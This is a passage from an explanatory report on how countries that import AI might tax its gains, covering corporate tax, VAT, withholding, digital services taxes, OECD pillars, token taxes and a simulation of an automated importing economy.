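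Dynan and colleagues suggest that Congress could prepare without acting too early by passing laws that take effect automatically. For example, the government could start buying shares for the public, or raise the tax on capital income, once capital's share of national income passes a set level. They argue that waiting for proof before passing any law is riskier, because if most of the gains go to wealthy owners, those owners may become powerful enough to block the tax.

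## Which countries can tax the gains

Congress can tax Anthropic, its employees and many of its shareholders because they are in the United States. Most other governments can't, because their countries import AI. Their households and businesses gain from using it, but the providers' profits arise abroad.

Under ordinary corporate tax rules, a country can tax the profit of a company that is based there or has a fixed place of business there, such as an office or a factory. Profit from a patent or an AI model is mostly attributed to the country where its legal owner is based. A provider can therefore serve millions of people in a country and owe it no profit tax. According to *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, from the Windfall Trust, a non-profit that works on the economic effects of AI, Google pays over 80% of its corporate tax in the United States but earns less than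 half of its revenue there.

### A German firm buys American AI

Suppose a German machine maker pays a US provider €1 million a year for AI that saves it €3 million in costs. The provider spends €900,000 supplying the service and keeps €100,000. Competition then forces the machine maker to cut its prices by a total of €1.5 million, and four-fifths of that benefits customers in other countries. The customers are factories that keep the savings as profit. German companies pay about 30% tax on profits.

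| Who gains | Yearly gain | Who can tax the profit | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| US provider | €100,000 | United States | €21,000 |
| Machine maker | €500,000 | Germany | €150,000 |
| Its German customers | €300,000 | Germany | €90,000 |
| Its customers elsewhere | €1,200,000 | Their own countries | Varies |

Germany can't tax the provider's profit, but it collects €240,000 in tax from German businesses, more than eleven times what the United States collects from the provider.

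The result is much worse for Germany if the €3 million was the pay of German staff who find no other work. The Windfall Trust reports that taxes and social contributions take an average of 34.9% of labour costs in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. At that rate, Germany would lose about €1.05 million.

Germany also does badly if the provider has no serious rival and raises its price to €2.9 million. The provider then makes a profit of €2 million, on which the United States can collect €420,000. The machine maker gains only €100,000, so Germany collects €30,000. If premise 1 is true, an importing country can tax much of AI's value through its own businesses. Otherwise, most of the gain leaves the country as a payment that the buyer deducts from its taxable profit.

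Some of the provider's profit may end up in a third country. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) notes that OpenAI's European customers contract with either its Irish company or its US parent. If the Irish company makes the sale, it pays the parent for the use of the model, and Ireland taxes what is left. The group sets that payment. Tax law requires it to match the price two independent companies would agree on, but this is hard to check because OpenAI doesn't license its best models to independent resellers on the same terms.

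### Taxing the payment instead of the profit

The user's country can avoid these problems by taxing what its residents pay. About 170 countries have a VAT, according to Bloomberg Government, though the United States does not. VAT on digital services normally goes to the country where the customer lives. If a German pays €20 a month for a chatbot, €3.19 is German VAT at 19%. If the provider's profit margin is 8%, which was Anthropic's margin in the third quarter excluding its donations, the US tax on its profit from the remaining €16.81 is €0.28.

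VAT raises much less from businesses, because most of them can deduct the VAT on their AI bills. Banks, insurers and hospitals generally can't, because they charge no VAT on most of their services. A German insurer with a €1 million AI bill would owe €190,000 of VAT and bear most or all of it.

Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation told Bloomberg Government that governments should extend VAT to digital services it doesn't yet cover instead of creating a tax on AI. Extending VAT would be simple to administer, but it wouldn't cover free chatbots.

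A withholding tax would reach business payments too. The German firm would withhold part of the €1 million and send it to the German government, so Germany would not need to collect the tax from a company in California. Countries mostly use such taxes on dividends, interest and royalties, and their treaties limit the rates. Germany's treaty with the United States sets the rate on royalties at zero, and a payment for access to a model usually counts as a payment for a service, not a royalty.

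Withholding is also a crude tax on a business with thin margins. At 15%, Germany would take €150,000 from a €1 million sale on which the provider makes a profit of €100,000. The provider would have to raise its price or stop selling, unless the United States gave it a tax credit large enough to cover the difference.

### Digital services taxes and American retaliation

Digital services taxes apply to revenue from a country's users, wherever the company books its profit. Governments that charge these taxes treat them as outside their tax treaties, which cover taxes on income. A 3% tax on the German firm's purchase would raise €30,000, or 30% of the provider's profit. The provider may pass some of that on, as Amazon's customers and sellers ended up paying most of the taxes on its fees.

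Britain's 2% tax covers search engines, social media and online marketplaces. A group must earn more than £500 million worldwide and more than £25 million from British users to be taxed, according to the UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review*. The tax raised £944 million in the financial year 2025–26, up 17% in a year, according to official data in Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026). That is less than 0.1% of British tax revenue. Only 32 companies paid the tax (Bloomberg Tax, *Share of Non-US Companies Paying UK Digital Services Tax Rises*, 2026).

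France's 3% tax falls mainly on online advertising and marketplaces. It raised about €700 million in 2024, according to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. Another amendment there gives a forecast of €881 million for 2026 and proposes doubling the rate to 6%. Its sponsors complain that technology companies move their profits to Ireland or Luxembourg and pay France only tens of millions in tax on billions in revenue. The forecast may be too high, because receipts fell by 2.5% in the first half of 2026, according to the French tax authority's *Les recettes fiscales collectées au 1er semestre 2026* (DGFiP, 2026).

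Britain's digital services tax covers search engines, social networks and marketplaces, so it does not apply to a Claude subscription. In September, campaign groups asked the British government to extend the tax to AI companies, in a letter that appears in Tax Justice UK's *Don't cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026). If Britain accounts for 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales, as assumed earlier, a 2% tax on their British sales would raise roughly £80 million a year.

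Retaliation could cost far more than that. The US government found in January 2021 that the British tax was unreasonable or discriminatory, according to the industry group CCIA (2026). Wossnig recounts that between 2019 and 2021 the United States investigated the taxes of six countries, including Britain and France, and prepared tariffs of 25%, then suspended the tariffs while the OECD looked for a common solution. The pressure resumed in 2025. Canada repealed its tax, Italy agreed to reform its own and India dropped its equalisation levy. Technology companies' Indian revenue is booming, but India now finds it harder to tax their profits, according to Business Today's *With the equalisation levy gone, how taxing digital profits has become complicated* (2026).

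In April 2026, President Trump threatened Britain with "a big tariff" (Lacey, 2026, *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*). In June he threatened an immediate 100% tariff on the exports of any country that taxes American digital services (CBS News, *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*). He said the tariff would override existing trade deals (Shrivastav, *President Donald Trump Warns Of 100% Tariffs*). Britain sells the United States more than £50 billion of goods a year, so even a small chance of such a tariff could outweigh the £944 million of revenue from its digital services tax.

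The European Union is nevertheless considering an EU-wide tax. In November, António Costa, president of the European Council, proposed taxing large technology companies to help pay for the EU's 2028–2034 budget, according to Euronews' *EU budget* (2026). The draft sets a 3% tax on turnover from digital advertising and other services, for companies with more than €750 million of turnover worldwide and at least €50 million in the EU. Talks on the necessary law are due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026). Such a tax would be harder for the United States to defeat by threatening one country at a time, but all the member states would have to agree to it.

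### The OECD agreements and a higher global tax

Britain introduced its tax in 2020 as a stopgap until governments agreed on new rules for taxing multinational companies. More than 140 countries backed a two-part plan at the OECD.

Pillar One would let the countries where customers live tax a quarter of the largest companies' residual profit, the part above 10% of revenue. Anthropic's margin is below 10%, so these countries would get nothing from it today. If it reached the $1 trillion of revenue and 27% margin that Damodaran forecasts for 2036, its residual profit would be $170 billion, and customers' countries could tax $42.5 billion of it. If Germany supplied 5% of the revenue, it could tax $2.1 billion of that profit and would collect about $640 million at a 30% rate. A 3% tax on the same German sales would raise $1.5 billion.

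Pillar Two sets a minimum tax of 15% for groups with revenue of at least €750 million. If a company pays only 5% in one country, its home country can collect the other 10%. If the home country doesn't, other countries where the company operates can. This backup rule does little for a country where a provider has customers but no staff or equipment.

Neither part of the OECD tax deal now gives other countries much power over American AI providers. The United States withdrew its support in January 2025, and Pillar One has stalled. In January 2026 the OECD countries and their partners agreed to exempt American multinationals from the rules that let other countries collect the difference when profits are taxed below 15%. Ireland can still charge its own 15% minimum on profits that American companies book there. The British government still calls its digital services tax temporary, but its fiscal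 watchdog expects the tax to raise £1.4 billion in 2030–31 (Bloomberg Tax, *Digital Services Tax Revenue in UK to Hit £1.4 Billion by 2031*, 2025).

The Windfall Trust wants governments to revive both parts and gradually strengthen them. Users' countries would tax 30%, 40% or even 50% of residual profits instead of 25%, and the minimum rate would rise to perhaps 25%. Each country would still set its own rate for smaller companies. The average corporate rate in the OECD is about 20%, so the tax would be progressive, with the largest multinationals paying a higher rate than local businesses.

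The OECD estimated that the 15% minimum would raise $155 billion to $190 billion a year. The Windfall Trust roughly estimates that a 25% minimum would raise at least $400 billion more. These sums would come from large companies in every industry, not just AI, and exempting American companies would reduce them considerably.

This breadth is useful if premise 1 is true. The Windfall Trust expects a few "superstar firms" to dominate each industry, and many of them would be firms that adopt AI. Its example is Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, which could replace drivers in many countries while paying most of its profit tax in the United States. The proposal would reach such profits, but not gains that competition passes on to passengers through lower fares.

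The Windfall Trust acknowledges that large companies might split themselves up to stay below the thresholds, and that the plan has no chance under the present US administration. It offers the plan for a future in which AI has caused a crisis and governments are willing to consider larger changes.

### Token taxes where people use AI

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for a token tax that goes to the country where the user is. The provider would add a percentage to the price of the tokens it bills. Only final consumers would pay, and small providers would be exempt. The researchers are particularly concerned about countries that have neither AI companies nor many advanced chips, where a tax on data centres would raise little. A tax on use would raise some money wherever people pay for AI.

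A provider might under-report its tokens. It could count the same text in a different way, pass off a cheap model as an expensive one or hide the tokens a model uses while it reasons. Irwin and colleagues would make the cloud company that runs the model check the figures in up to three stages:

1. **Black-box audit.** The cloud company keeps its own record of use, and the tax authority compares it with the provider's report. Nobody outside the provider has to see how the model works.
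2. **Norm tax.** If the count remains in doubt, the provider pays for the average number of tokens that this type of model uses. Norway takes a similar approach to oil companies. The averages would differ by language, because models split some languages into more tokens than others.
3. **White-box audit.** If that fails too, the provider must show independent auditors how the model produced its output.

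Irwin and colleagues say researchers have not yet solved the technical problems in the first two stages, so a government would have to start with the third, which companies will resist most because it exposes their trade secrets.

If the tax is a percentage of the bill, the tax authority may not need to count tokens, because it can check invoices, as it already does for VAT. For a German subscriber, a 10% tax would work much like raising the VAT on AI from 19% to 29%. Counting tokens matters if the government charges a fixed amount per token or wants to tax free use.

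Open-weight models are a harder problem because a company can run one on its own computers, leaving no provider or cloud company to keep records. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, along with hardware that reports how its owner uses it. That is a lot of surveillance for a tax that exempts business use, such as a law firm running a model for its own lawyers. The lack of records does matter for companies that use their own models to serve consumers, and for people who run models at home.

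The main alternative Irwin and colleagues discuss is a tax on the arithmetic operations that chips perform, known as FLOPs. This would be easier to audit than a token tax. But if a provider found a way to write the same 1,000 tokens with half the computing, the FLOP tax would halve even though the text was worth just as much to the user. They argue that a token tax would stay the same. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but revenue from their own percentage tax would also fall if competition led providers to pass the saving on to customers. They are open to combining the token and FLOP taxes, and list public wealth funds and running AI as a public utility as possible additions.

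They expect the United States and China to oppose token taxes, as the United States opposes digital services taxes. They propose that a group of countries act together, and point out that the EU passed its privacy and AI laws despite American objections. Like those laws, a token tax would apply to companies from every country, but so do digital services taxes, and that has not protected them from retaliation.

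### A simulation in which the provider keeps the surplus

Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, simulated a country that imports its AI. The model has 2,000 households, one firm representing all businesses, a government and the rest of the world. Every payment one of them makes is received by another. Robots gradually replace routine workers, and AI replaces office and professional workers, on a schedule Wossnig sets in advance.

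Competition drives the return on robots and data centres down to almost nothing, but the foreign AI company faces no such competition because nobody can copy its model. It charges the country's businesses a licence fee equal to a quarter of the value added in office and professional work, or about 13% of national output every year. The fee is economic rent, and Wossnig calls it mobile because the company can book it in whichever country it likes. In his results, this rent is the only surplus that lasts once the economy has automated.

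| Policy | Yearly revenue, share of output | Share of the country's capital in foreign hands |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporate tax only | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% withholding tax, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2% | 48% |

In Wossnig's model, corporate tax raises nothing because businesses deduct the licence fee and have hardly any other profit. The robot tax is easy to collect but does not tax the fee. The withholding tax and the levy on AI revenue, which resembles a digital services tax, both tax the fee, and moving the data centres abroad makes no difference to either. Wossnig also rejects token taxes, although his model does not include tokens. A token tax set as a percentage of the price would tax the fee as his levy does, but the version that Irwin and colleagues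 propose exempts businesses, which pay the fee in his model.

The rates are far above current practice. Treaties rarely allow a 30% withholding tax, and the 10% levy is five times the British rate. Companies would also respond to the taxes. When Wossnig lets the AI company book part of the fee in a low-tax country, combined revenue from the levy and the withholding tax falls from 7.6% of output to 5.3%. When he lets it offer less AI, output ends up about a fifth lower than without the taxes.

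The ownership figures are less reliable than the revenue figures. The basic model has no trade in goods, so the AI company can only use its fees to buy the country's businesses. If it spends them all on goods instead, its share of the capital falls to zero, though the country also invests less and becomes poorer.

Wossnig's central result contradicts premise 1, because the lasting surplus goes to the AI provider and not to users, adopting firms or their customers. This result depends on his assumption of a fixed licence fee. He chose a quarter as an illustration, drawing on studies that found rising profit margins across American industry, and did not estimate the fee from AI companies' accounts. He acknowledges that the leading AI companies still lose money. An eighth of British output would be nearly £400 billion a year, whereas British customers now pay Anthropic and OpenAI about £4 billion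 on the 5% assumption.

The simulation also leaves out most of what consumers gain from cheaper goods, so most of the benefits that premise 1 assigns to customers could not appear in its results. It is better evidence about which taxes would work if premise 2 failed than about whether premise 2 will fail.

Wossnig tests this by letting rival providers and open-weight models push the fee down. With enough competition, the fee disappears, and so does the foreign owner's growing share of the country's capital. He concludes that an importing country has three choices: tax the fee and risk American tariffs, support open-weight models and give up the revenue, or accept the loss. The second choice may cost less revenue than he suggests, because his revenue figures include taxes on companies, robots and AI but not taxes on wages or spending. In the German example, cutting the price of AI from €2.9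 million to €1 million raised the machine maker's German tax bill from €30,000 to €600,000, assuming it kept its own prices the same.
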